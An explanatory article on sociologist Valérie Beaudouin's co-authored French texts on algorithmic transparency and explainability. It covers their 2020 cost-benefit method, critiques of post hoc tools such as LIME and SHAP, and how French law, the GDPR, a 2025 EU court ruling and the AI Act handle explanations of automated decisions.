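# Valérie Beaudouin's French-language writing on algorithmic accountability and transparency

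## Who is Valérie Beaudouin, and what has she written in French about algorithms?

Valérie Beaudouin is a French sociologist at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a social science research institution and graduate school in Paris. She studies how people design and use the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of her work concerns algorithmic accountability (who has to answer for a decision that a computer program made or influenced) and algorithmic transparency (what outsiders can find out about the program). She has written a handful of texts in French on these subjects, almost all with co-authors. In 2020, she and eight colleagues at the engineering school Télécom Paris proposed a method for deciding how much explanation an algorithm needs. From 2022 she took a more sociological approach, studying who talks about "AI ethics" and what effects the label has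 when people use it.

### From text statistics to AI ethics

Beaudouin came to AI from statistics and the study of texts. According to *Valérie Beaudouin*, her profile on the Télécom Paris site, she graduated in 1991 from ENSAE, the French national school of statistics and economics, and took a doctorate in language sciences at EHESS in 2000. Her book on the verse of Corneille and Racine applied computational linguistics to some 80,000 lines of their plays. Until 2008 she ran a laboratory on the uses of technology at France Telecom's research division. That laboratory later became Sense, the social-science group at the telecoms company Orange. Julia Velkovska, Beaudouin's most frequent co-author on AI ethics, works at Sense.

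Before she turned to AI, Beaudouin mostly studied what people write and read online. Télécom Paris' *#TélécomiennesInTech*, a staff portrait from March 2021, mentions self-publishing, amateur film criticism and the collective memory of the First World War. She studied the memory of the war with the French national library, in a partnership that Polytechnique Insights' *Valérie Beaudouin* identifies as the Bibli-Lab.

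By the time of that portrait she was professor of sociology at Télécom Paris and a member of its Operational AI Ethics programme, which brings together applied mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, law and sociology. By 2022 she had moved to EHESS. The programme of an EHESS conference that October, *L'IA au prisme des sciences humaines et sociales* (2022), lists her at the Centre d'étude des mouvements sociaux (CEMS), a sociology research centre. She is now a director of studies, the senior teaching rank at EHESS, and Télécom Paris lists her as a visiting professor on its AI ethics team. In 2026 she was still at CEMS and, according to Paris IEA, co-organised a seminar that included a session on decision-support algorithms in public administration.

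### The French texts, in order of date

- March 2020, a translation. *Identifier le « bon » niveau d'explicabilité pour une situation donnée* (2020), by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, went onto the French open archive HAL on 13 March. Beaudouin's eight co-authors are Florence d'Alché-Buc, Isabelle Bloch, David Bounie, Stéphan Clémençon, James Eagan, Winston Maxwell, Pavlo Mozharovskyi and Jayneel Parekh. Its subject is how to find the "right" level of explainability for a given situation, by a three-step method that ends in weighing costs against benefits. The English original is a short paper that csauthors.net's *Valérie Beaudouin*, a publication list, places in the proceedings of a workshop at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Both versions summarise a much longer English report by the same nine people, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020),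 by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues.
- April 2021, a press interview. On her profile page Télécom Paris links to a piece in the magazine *Capital* under the title « Il faudrait passer du big data au smart data » ("we should move from big data to smart data"), and introduces her as a professor of sociology who teaches ethics.
- 2022, a call for papers. Beaudouin and Velkovska, in *« Éthique de l'IA »*, invited field studies of AI ethics for a special issue of *Réseaux*, a French journal on communication and technology. Proposals were due on 1 September 2022.
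- September 2023, an introduction to that issue. Beaudouin and Velkovska (2023), in *'Ethics of AI' field research*, present its studies of how people use the label "AI ethics". The piece fills pages 9 to 27 of number 240, and the title here is that of its English version.
- September 2023, a journal article in the same issue, by Beaudouin and Winston Maxwell. They examine the dispute between the American newsroom ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Cairn.info's *Artificial intelligence and the social sciences*, a reading list from the French journals platform, includes an English translation by Sophie Domingues-Montanari.
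- 31 May 2024, two talks at a study day on the issue. The programme, EHESS's *Éthique de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), has Beaudouin and Velkovska presenting « Enquêter sur l'éthique de l'IA » ("investigating AI ethics"), and Beaudouin and Maxwell presenting the COMPAS study.

She has also joined public discussions. *AI, society and cultural sciences*, from Inalco, the Paris institute of languages and civilisations, announces a round table at which she is a speaker. One of the questions for discussion was whether AI-based forms of government are compatible with democracy and the rule of law.

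Beaudouin co-wrote all of the scholarly texts. This matters most for the 2020 text, whose nine authors include a lawyer, an economist and several computer scientists. It would be a mistake to quote its passages on constitutional law or neural networks as the view of one sociologist.

Two other French items on the subject are not Beaudouin's, though they could be mistaken for her work. David Bounie and Winston Maxwell wrote the first, a September 2019 opinion article in *Le Monde* on whether the explainability of algorithms is a fundamental right, as Télécom Paris' *Is the explicability of algorithms a fundamental right?* (2019) confirms. Astrid Bertrand, Bounie and Maxwell gave the second, a talk on 7 December 2020 about the Télécom Paris team's work. ARCSI, a French association of information-security specialists, wrote it up in *Le pouvoir des algorithmes qui nous gouvernent* (2020). The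 talk is easy to confuse with Beaudouin's work because it used the same distinction between explaining a whole algorithm and explaining one decision, and discussed the prediction of reoffending in the United States.

### The vocabulary, applied to a refused loan

In 2020, Beaudouin and eight co-authors defined their terms before proposing anything, because policy documents called for "explainability" without settling what it meant. A hypothetical refused loan shows what each term covers. A bank runs every application through a model trained on its past loans. The model gives one applicant a low score, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know why.

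In their French text, Beaudouin and colleagues use *transparence* (transparency) broadly, to include access to raw data whether or not anyone can understand them. A bank would be transparent in this sense if it handed over its model's source code, the data the model learned from and every number inside it, though few applicants would understand more as a result.

Explainability (*explicabilité*) is the capacity to make that raw material understandable to a person. The nine treat it as a synonym of interpretability (*interprétabilité*), which data scientists tend to prefer. In a footnote to the English report, Beaudouin and colleagues cite the dictionary of the Académie française, which defines *interprétable* as something that can be given a meaning. They infer that the French noun would refer more to understanding a particular decision. The French text does not have this footnote, only a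 remark that other definitions exist.

What the applicant can learn depends on whether the explanation is global or local. A global explanation describes how the algorithm works as a whole. The English report compares it to a car's user manual. For the bank's model, it might cover the model's purpose, data, accuracy and known limits. The nine authors want more detail when the risk is higher, and less where details would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. They also set a minimum, saying that it isn't a meaningful explanation to tell people that the model is a neural network approximating a complicated function. It may be more useful to state what the model was trained to achieve. A model trained to avoid defaults and one trained to maximise profit could reject different people, and an applicant can understand that without any mathematics.

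A local explanation is an account of one decision, here the refusal of a loan. Following the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and her colleagues, the nine expect a useful one to show at least one of three things: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, or why two similar applicants got different answers. They particularly favour counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have produced the desired outcome. An applicant can work towards the income that would have secured the loan, but has little use for learning that the bank would have lent to someone living in another country. They also see a place for some questions about things the applicant cannot change, such as "What would happen if I were male?", because the answer may expose discrimination. The French text mentions that American banks already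 have to give the main reason for refusing a loan, which is a minimal local explanation.

The English report gives "post hoc", meaning that the explanation is produced after the fact, as another name for local explainability. The French text mistakenly has « explicabilité ad hoc » at that point, but correctly uses « post hoc » for the same family of techniques a few paragraphs later.

The other terms concern what happens if the applicant complains. Traceability (*traçabilité*) is the ability to find out which factors went into the score. It usually requires logs, which are records the system makes as it runs. Auditability (*auditabilité*) is the ability of an examiner to evaluate the system thoroughly, which is hard to do without the relevant records. Accountability (*responsabilité*) means having to answer for the algorithm's decisions, so the bank, for instance, cannot reply that the computer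 decided. The French word is broader than the English one because it also covers legal liability, so a French reader may think the text is about who pays damages when its authors mean something more general.

### How the terms fit together

In the French text, Beaudouin and her eight co-authors rank these ideas. Transparency is broader than explainability, which adds value to it by making the raw data intelligible. Neither is sufficient in itself, but both help with traceability and auditability, which are essential to accountability. They place accountability at the top, as the « summum » of algorithmic governance. On this view, the explanation given to the applicant is valuable largely because it helps someone hold the bank to account.

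The nine authors acknowledge in the English report that this is one arrangement among several. Bernhard Waltl and Roland Vogl reverse the order and make transparency a part of explainability. The European Commission puts explainability, traceability and communication together under transparency. Some practitioners use "interpretability" for the global account that an expert needs and "explainability" for the local account that a user gets. The nine consider these differences unimportant, except as a sign that nobody has agreed on the terms. That seems a little too relaxed, because a rule that demands "transparency" from the bank could require it to publish code or to write the applicant a clear letter, depending on which definition the regulator had in mind.

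### Why a deep learning model is hard to explain

With some models, the bank can give reasons for a refusal, as the example has assumed so far. A decision tree sends each application through a series of explicit tests (income above a threshold, no missed payments), and a person with enough time can retrace the path that led to the refusal. But Beaudouin and colleagues point out that when a tree has hundreds or thousands of branches, explaining a decision to a user requires shortcuts. Researchers in the 1970s were already looking for ways to explain "expert systems", programs built from rules written by human specialists.

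In deep learning, nobody programs the criteria for a good borrower. A neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations, forms its own internal rules from past cases by adjusting its parameters until its predictions improve. The result can be very accurate, but the nine describe the parameters as "virtually incomprehensible for humans". The code contains no line such as "refuse if income is too low", because what the network has learned is spread across a great many numbers, none of which need correspond to an idea that a loan officer would recognise.

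High accuracy does not show that a network has learned the right thing. The English report gives the example of an image classifier, trained to tell dogs from wolves, that could mistake a dog for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. A lending model could similarly rely on an accidental pattern in the bank's records, and a good overall score on test data would not reveal it. Ordinary software testing is of limited help because it checks a program's behaviour against a complete description of what the program should do. In the French text, Beaudouin and colleagues say that writing such a description is the greatest difficulty in certifying a neural network.

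Engineers therefore often explain a network without looking inside it. LIME, one method in the English report, would make many slightly altered copies of the application and record the bank's model's answer to each. It would then fit a much simpler model that uses few features and gives similar answers for cases close to the original. The applicant might then hear that income and length of employment counted most. But this describes the simple model, and the report's nine authors say such methods make "an educated guess", with no guarantee that the explanation matches what happened inside the bank's model.

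That admission also raises a problem for their definitions. If explaining an algorithm means making raw information about it intelligible, LIME hardly qualifies, because it doesn't use the network's code or parameters. A bank could use LIME to send every refused applicant a clear and plausible reason while keeping the model secret. To check whether the reason was true, an auditor would still need the logs and access to the model.

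## How does the French text of 2020 decide how much explanation is enough, and how does it relate to the English report?

In the French text, Beaudouin and her eight co-authors argue that the right amount of explanation depends on the situation, and that an explanation is worth giving only if its benefits to society exceed its costs. They decide on the amount in three steps. They first ask who needs the explanation and what is at stake, then look at what the available techniques can provide, and finally choose what to show people, taking the costs into account.

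### Step one: the situation

The authors sort the relevant circumstances into four groups of "contextual factors":

- **Recipient:** who will receive the explanation, how expert they are and how much time they have.
- **Impact:** what harm the algorithm could do, and how an explanation might help. Generally, the greater the possible harm, the greater the benefit of explaining.
- **Regulation:** which rules apply and which fundamental rights are at stake.
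- **Operations:** whether the system needs explanations to do its job, for instance to obtain a safety certificate or win its users' trust.

In the English report, Beaudouin and colleagues show how much the recipient of an explanation matters with the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. That explanation would be useless to an engineer investigating the failure, who needs a detailed record of everything the car's systems did. But the detailed record would overwhelm the driver, so more detail can make an explanation worse, even apart from its cost.

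Beaudouin and her eight co-authors separate operational needs from ethical and legal ones because companies already have their own reasons to explain. A radiologist may want to know what a diagnosis is based on, and an explanation can expose a flaw that the average accuracy score does not show. Winston Maxwell, the lawyer among the nine, says in Télécom Paris's announcement of the report that industry is mainly motivated by operational requirements. But suppliers and their customers often ignore harm to other people, such as hidden discrimination. The English report therefore argues that regulation is necessary to get enough explanation.

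### Step two: the tools

Post hoc methods leave the model unchanged and produce a separate, approximate account of its behaviour. The French text names three, including LIME and SHAP. LIME imitates the model around one case with a simpler model. SHAP scores each feature of a case for its contribution to the result, using the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds to every possible smaller team. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that an exact calculation must consider every combination of features. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores.

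Saliency maps, the third method, mostly explain decisions about images. *Explainable AI techniques* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), written for the research lab of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives the example of a network that detects the digit 0 in a 28 by 28 pixel image. The network turns the brightness values of the 784 pixels into one score. The method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change that score, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

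Hybrid models build the explanation into the system, usually by combining machine learning with explicit rules or logic. The English report describes rules that prepare the data before a network receives it, rules that filter its output, and constraints inside the network. For instance, medical knowledge can direct a network to the relevant part of a scan. In another design, engineers write a dictionary of permitted rules and training only teaches the system which ones to apply, so every action corresponds to a rule that someone can read.

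The nine co-authors argued that explainability and accuracy often conflict, largely because engineers had built most algorithms with only accuracy in mind. They expected the conflict to ease as hybrid designs spread.

Researchers have since found more reasons to doubt the post hoc methods. Berkouk and colleagues report that these methods lack robustness and that scientists do not agree on what counts as a valid explanation. They describe an experiment in which Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues altered an image imperceptibly. The network still made the right prediction, but the saliency map highlighted the wrong pixels. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites similar attacks that made LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations.

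SHAP can mislead even when nobody attacks it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example small enough to check by hand in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is yes, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. The case to explain is the one where both inputs are yes, so the output is 1.

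The average output over all four possible cases is 0.75. Learning that the first input is yes raises the average by 0.25, to 1. But if we already know that the second input is yes, the average is 1.25, and learning about the first lowers it by 0.25, to 1. SHAP averages the two changes and gives the first input a score of zero. The same calculation gives the second input 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to the input that makes no difference in this case, even though the other input settles the result by itself. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacement scores based on logic.

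In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for tabular data, the kind in a loan application. They start with all the models of a certain type that would give the applicant the same result. They call an explanation informative if the models that also fit the explanation form a less complex set, where a set's complexity is how well its models can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, and counterfactual explanations, which the nine authors particularly favoured, are uninformative for smooth functions in general. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is guaranteed to be shallow, and counterfactuals become informative if small changes in the input are guaranteed to cause only limited changes in the output.

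These results matter for the third step, which weighs an explanation's benefits against its costs. A false but plausible explanation could do harm, for example by leading a refused applicant to fix the wrong problem. None of the seven costs in the French text covers this harm.

### Step three: what to show, and what it costs

The third step is to choose the explanations that people will receive. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest a user's manual as a global explanation. Someone has to decide whether it should include the source code or the training data, and which biases and restrictions on use it should mention. For local explanations, the options include a dashboard for testing "what if" scenarios, a saliency map, and access to the log of the decision. The designer must also decide how many factors to show and how long to keep the logs.

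The authors then list seven kinds of cost. Most of the examples here come from the English report:

1. **Design and integration.** Requirements differ between applications, contexts and countries, so one solution rarely suits them all.
2. **Lost accuracy.** Banks gave explainability as one reason for not adopting better systems against money laundering. By the estimates in the report, criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and the authorities seize less than 1% of them, so even a small loss of accuracy could be expensive.
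3. **Logs.** They cost money to create and store, and privacy rules often require their early deletion. But if an airport's face-recognition gate keeps no data, a traveller it turns away can't find out why, and it is hard to test whether the gate works less well for some skin colours.
4. **Trade secrets.** Forced disclosure interferes with a form of property, and may hurt small competitors more than large ones.
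5. **Security.** Criminals who know how a fraud detector works can avoid it.
6. **Less freedom in future decisions.** Giving a reason creates an implicit rule, which the decision-maker will have to take into account next time.
7. **Slower innovation.** A duty to explain can delay a product's launch.

Whether the sixth cost is really a cost depends on who is affected. A bank may dislike being held to the reasons it gave last year, but a customer who wants consistent treatment would probably see that as a benefit.

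The rule is that the net social benefit, meaning total benefits minus total costs, « doit être supérieur à zéro » ("must be greater than zero"). The authors add that when an algorithm has a high impact, the benefits often outweigh the costs. They still want the costs considered each time, so that the form and detail of a compulsory explanation suit the situation.

### A song and a collision

The French text applies the rule to two cases, each in a sentence. For an algorithm that recommends music, the authors say the benefits of explanation are minor. The four factors show why, since the recipient is a listener with a few seconds to spare and the worst likely harm is a song they don't enjoy. A line such as "because you played this artist" would cost little and might be worth having, but a detailed log of every recommendation would not be worth its cost.

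The authors' answer assumes that the listener is asking for the explanation. The result could be different for a musician whose songs the service has stopped recommending, who may be losing income and would benefit much more from an explanation than the listener would.

The other case is the image-recognition algorithm in a self-driving car. After a collision, an explanation has major benefits because it can help establish the cause. People may have died, and the investigators who receive the explanation have the expertise and time to study it. A saliency map might show which parts of the camera image influenced the algorithm, and a log could show what the car did next. In the English report, Beaudouin and colleagues expect the authorities to demand the source code too, even though this could compromise trade secrets.

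But investigators can only read a log if the car was already keeping one. The manufacturer must therefore decide in advance how much to record, and pay to record every journey, including those that end safely. The English report mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which in a self-driving car could hold only the last three hours of driving data. That limits storage and the intrusion on privacy, and would usually be enough to investigate a crash, but it would be less useful for finding a fault that developed over several months.

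### A threshold does not choose a level

The rule excludes any explanation whose cost exceeds its benefit, but it doesn't rank those that pass. In an invented example, a brief explanation has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, while a detailed one has a benefit of 14 and a cost of 11. Both pass because their net benefits, 6 and 3, are above zero. The brief one is better, since the extra detail adds 7 to the cost but only 4 to the benefit.

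The French summary promises a method for reaching the "optimal" level of explainability, but it leaves out the sentence that turns its test into a way of choosing a level. That sentence is in the English report, which states that the ideal explanation "maximizes net social welfare". With the figures above, that criterion selects the brief explanation.

The figures are the harder problem, because nobody knows how to put a number on the benefit of understanding why a bank refused a loan. The nine say in the English report that many of the costs are difficult to quantify too. They suggest scoring each cost as low, medium or high and comparing it with the corresponding benefits. This is a sensible way to make sure nobody forgets a cost, but somebody still has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the costs. The scores alone don't settle that if, for example, the benefit is high, three costs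 are low and two are medium.

### Who does the weighing, and can they weigh rights?

The French text does not specify who decides how much explanation is enough. In the English report, Beaudouin and colleagues describe a procedure for risky systems, based on the "safety case" that regulators use for offshore oil rigs. The algorithm's operator lists what could go wrong, estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and proposes measures to reduce the risk, including explanations. An independent body, such as a safety or AI ethics regulator, then tests the operator's assessment and can improve it. The final measures bind the operator, and the regulator can inspect and impose penalties. For less risky systems, an internal committee may be enough.

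The outside review matters because the operator bears many of the seven costs, while most of the benefits go to others. Without it, the operator would have good reason to exaggerate the value of its trade secrets. A regulator can correct for this only if it knows enough to challenge the operator's estimates, and much of the information it needs will come from the operator.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation. If a full explanation would help one wrongly refused applicant but cost the bank and its other customers more than the applicant would gain, the net benefit would be negative, and under the rule the bank should not have to provide it. Someone who believes the applicant has a right to the explanation would reply that this calculation is irrelevant, since a right is supposed to protect people precisely when ignoring them would be cheaper for everyone else.

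The nine authors partly answer this by weighing costs and benefits to fill gaps where the law has not yet settled what kind of explanation is due, so the weighing need not override a right that a court or constitution already recognises. But they also write that laws generally impose explanations when the collective benefits exceed the costs, which makes the legal duty itself sound like a result of that weighing. Their remark that costs "often" give way when the impact is high does not settle the matter, because it describes the usual outcome and the applicant in the example is an exception.

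The English report comes closest to a solution when it discusses logs. It notes that the EU's highest court struck down a 2006 directive on storing telephone and internet traffic data for interfering disproportionately with privacy. The report explains that a proportionality test asks whether a measure is necessary for a legitimate aim, and in particular whether it is the least intrusive means available. This protects rights more than adding up costs and benefits does, since a large public benefit can't excuse an unnecessary intrusion. However, the report also describes conflicts between rights as "forms of costs that need to be weighed", and doesn't say which test should apply if they give different results.

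### One argument in three documents

The English report is 66 pages long, and the short English paper, *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), is four. The French summary keeps the three steps, the four factors, the seven costs and the main legal examples. It omits the maximising criterion, the scoring, the regulator's role, the glossary, the warning about methods such as LIME and most of the worked examples. A reader who has only the French text will therefore find the method cruder than the one proposed in English.

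Télécom Paris says that the short paper also "provides further clarifications". The most useful one is a pair of lists that gather the options for global and local explanations in one place. The French version adds no argument of its own to the short English paper. It even repeats its mistakes, such as "SyLI" for SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. But some of the wording changes in translation:

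| Short English paper | French text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "economic" considerations | « financières » | Suggests money, though the authors also count harm to privacy and security |
| "when and how" to explain | « le pourquoi et le comment » | "When" becomes "why", which hides the possibility that no explanation is due |
| net benefit "should remain positive" | « doit être supérieur à zéro » | Sounds more like a strict requirement |
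| "dominant position" | « position anticoncurrentielle » | A company's market power becomes anticompetitive behaviour |
| "ranking algorithms" | « classement des algorithmes » | Algorithms that rank things become the ranking of algorithms |
| "post-hoc" approaches | « ad hoc », in the abstract and introduction | "After the fact" becomes "for this particular purpose" |
| accountability as "nirvana" | « summum » | Loses the joke but keeps the meaning |

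The French text's word for accountability, *responsabilité*, can also mean liability, and this second meaning seems to have passed back into English. The title of Télécom Paris' English web page, *1st report of the Operational AI Ethics initiative*, refers to the "explicability and liability of algorithms".

The French text does not name its translator. Beaudouin may have checked the translation or written parts of it, but the document doesn't show this, so its wording isn't evidence of her views. Where the wording matters, the English report is the safer guide to what she and her co-authors meant.

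## What do French and EU law require to be explained, and what do Beaudouin and her co-authors say about it?

Beaudouin and her eight co-authors treat the law as one of the circumstances that determine how much explanation an algorithm needs. In their 2020 French text, they argue that governments must explain algorithmic decisions because of people's constitutional and human rights. Companies generally must do so only if they hold a special position of power or trust, or if a specific law requires it.

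### Why governments and companies have different duties

According to Beaudouin and her colleagues, when a government uses an algorithm, people and courts must be able to understand the reasons for a decision, repeat the calculation to look for errors, and judge whether the system intrudes on other rights, such as privacy, more than its purpose justifies.

Their American case concerned the second of these. The Houston school district rated its teachers with scores that a software company calculated from pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a bad score. The company kept its formulas secret, so no teacher could check whether her score was right. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their claim to trial under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the state takes something from them. The judge thought the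 company could keep its formulas secret, but that if this made a fair procedure impossible, the district should stop using the scores for such decisions.

The European case concerned SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that combined records from several public agencies to pick out people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. On 5 February 2020, five weeks before the French text went online, the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so the court could not verify that the intrusion was justified.

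Both cases called for more than an explanation in the everyday sense. A Houston teacher could not have recalculated a low score from a clear letter giving the main reasons for it.

For companies, Beaudouin and her co-authors look for a relationship that creates a heightened duty of fairness or loyalty, such as when a company has a dominant position under competition law or its users trust it or depend on it. A shop that makes nearly all its sales through one online marketplace would be a plausible example. But many private decisions with serious consequences don't fit this description. An employer who rejects a job applicant by algorithm may have no dominant position and no prior relationship with the applicant, so any duty to explain would have to come from a specific law.

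### What a French public body has to disclose

French law requires public bodies to explain decisions based on algorithms, and Beaudouin and her co-authors describe its requirements as particularly strict. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 added article L. 311-3-1 to the *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration*, which governs people's dealings with public bodies. The article requires any individual decision based on algorithmic processing to carry an explicit notice of that fact, according to the text quoted in a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A person who asks must also receive the rules that define the processing and the main features of how the public body applied them.

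In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question about the national family benefits office, the deputy Paula Forteza gives social benefits, student grants and tax calculations as examples. *Les algorithmes publics*, data.gouv.fr's guide for public bodies, points out that the duties also cover decisions about companies and associations.

The French text lists four things that the public body must disclose. They come from the implementing article, R. 311-3-1-2, which also requires an intelligible form. An invented and much simplified case shows what each one adds. A benefits office cuts a tenant's monthly housing benefit from €240 to €150. Its program takes her rent, up to a ceiling of €400, and subtracts a fifth of her monthly income. When she asks for an explanation, the office must tell her:

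1. How much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way. The program calculated the new amount and no official reviewed it.
2. Which data it used and where they came from. The landlord reported a rent of €450, and her employer reported an income of €1,250 for the month.
3. The parameters and their weights, as applied to her. The ceiling is €400 and the weight on income is 0.2.
4. The operations it performed. It lowered the rent to the ceiling, multiplied the income by 0.2 and subtracted one from the other, so 400 − 250 = 150.

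The tenant can now find the mistake. She normally earns €800, and her employer's figure included a one-off payment of €450. With her usual income, the benefit would be 400 − 160 = 240. If the office had told her only that income was the main factor, she would have had a local explanation but no way to tell which figure was wrong.

The list suits a formula written by officials much better than a neural network, because the office could print out every one of the network's weights and the tenant would learn nothing. A tool such as LIME could give a simpler, readable account, but it might not match what the network did. French law avoids part of this problem by restricting the use of some systems. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

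The procedure also has weaknesses. The tenant has to ask for the details, and under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), the request counts as refused if the office doesn't reply within a month. The article also exempts certain official secrets, including those that protect the search for offences. A French counterpart to SyRI might therefore be exempt from the duty, even though fraud detection led to the Dutch ruling.

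The government's text in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018) made fully automated decisions void without the notice. The notice is also compulsory when an official makes the final decision with an algorithm's help, but the amendment does not make that decision void if the notice is missing.

### How the EU's rules compared in 2020

Beaudouin and her co-authors compare the French rule with two EU regulations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one that requires online marketplaces and search engines to explain how they rank the businesses that appear on them. The French text and its English original both cite the second as Regulation 2018/1150, but the correct number is 2019/1150.

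| | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| French code | Public bodies | An individual decision based wholly or partly on an algorithm | The four disclosures, on request |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Platform regulation | Online marketplaces and search engines | Ranking | The main parameters that affect it |

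The platform regulation mainly calls for a global explanation. A hotel can learn what generally moves businesses up or down a booking site, but not necessarily why it dropped to the third page last week. Beaudouin and her colleagues see in the regulation's wording a difficult balance between giving users complete information they can understand and protecting trade secrets and preventing outsiders from manipulating the rankings. They find the regulation more detailed than the GDPR, which they say requires "only" meaningful information about the logic.

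Beaudouin and her co-authors judged the French rule and the platform regulation to be the most ambitious attempts so far to regulate explainability, in a field still at the « stade embryonnaire » ("embryonic stage"), but added that even these left many aspects open to interpretation. Even in the tenant's case, which involves only simple arithmetic, the "degree" of the algorithm's contribution could be a percentage, a word such as "decisive" or a description of who did what.

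### What the EU's highest court has since required

The GDPR's requirement to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" turned out to demand more than Beaudouin and her co-authors' word "only" suggests. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give this information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to do in practice.

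The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

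This is very close to the distinction the nine drew between transparency and explainability. A firm that discloses its code has been transparent in their sense, but may still have broken the law. The Court also said that it "could" be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, one of several options the nine list for explaining a single decision.

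Firms that use post hoc methods such as LIME may have trouble meeting the requirement to explain what was "actually applied". A firm could send the customer a clear and plausible letter based on LIME's approximation without describing the procedure that produced the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected national rules that automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at risk. A firm that wants to withhold information must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the rights and interests on each side. This supports the nine authors' view that secrecy should be weighed case by case, and the English report's argument that someone other than the operator should check that assessment.

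The Court's ruling gives less support to Beaudouin and her co-authors' rule that an explanation's benefits to society must exceed its costs. A decision about a €10-a-month phone contract looks fairly low-impact, and under that rule the firm could have argued that explaining it wasn't worth the trouble. The Court instead asked what the customer needed to understand and challenge the decision. It weighs competing interests once a firm invokes secrecy or the protection of someone else's data, but the customer does not first have to show that an explanation would benefit society.

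Beaudouin and her co-authors were right about how much remained open. This answer came almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The French text does not cover the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed later, in 2021. Readers can still compare the text's arguments with article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

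Article 86 of the AI Act, in the Commission's current text on its AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, including those used in education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, except those for critical infrastructure.

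The system's role corresponds to the first of the four French disclosures. The "main elements" could include some of the other three, but article 86 does not specifically require the sources of the data, the weights or the operations. Article 86 also applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The tenant's program follows a formula that people wrote, so the Act probably would not cover it, but the French code still would.

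In another respect, article 86 goes further than anything the nine could cite in 2020. Employers and banks owe the explanation even if they have no dominant position or relationship of trust with the applicant, and public authorities owe it too. The duty depends mostly on what the system is for and how badly the decision affects someone. That fits the authors' general claim that greater impact calls for more explanation. The article makes their division between public and private bodies less important, though they did allow for specific laws that bind companies.

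Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 would then apply mainly to decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help, such as a loan officer's decision to refuse an application after reading a score.

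BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" in the Austrian case should also apply to article 86. It also wants official guidelines, because it fears that without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation". The guidelines it proposes would tell companies to give explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. Article 86 leaves these basic questions open, which suggests that the complaint Beaudouin and her co-authors make about open-ended wording applies to this law too.

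### Did the 2026 delay postpone article 86?

The EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

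Formally, the delay does not cover article 86. The lawmakers postponed sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. They did not amend article 86, which is in chapter IX and falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The reason for the delay also does not apply very well to article 86, since a bank hardly needs a technical standard to tell an applicant what part a score played in its decision.

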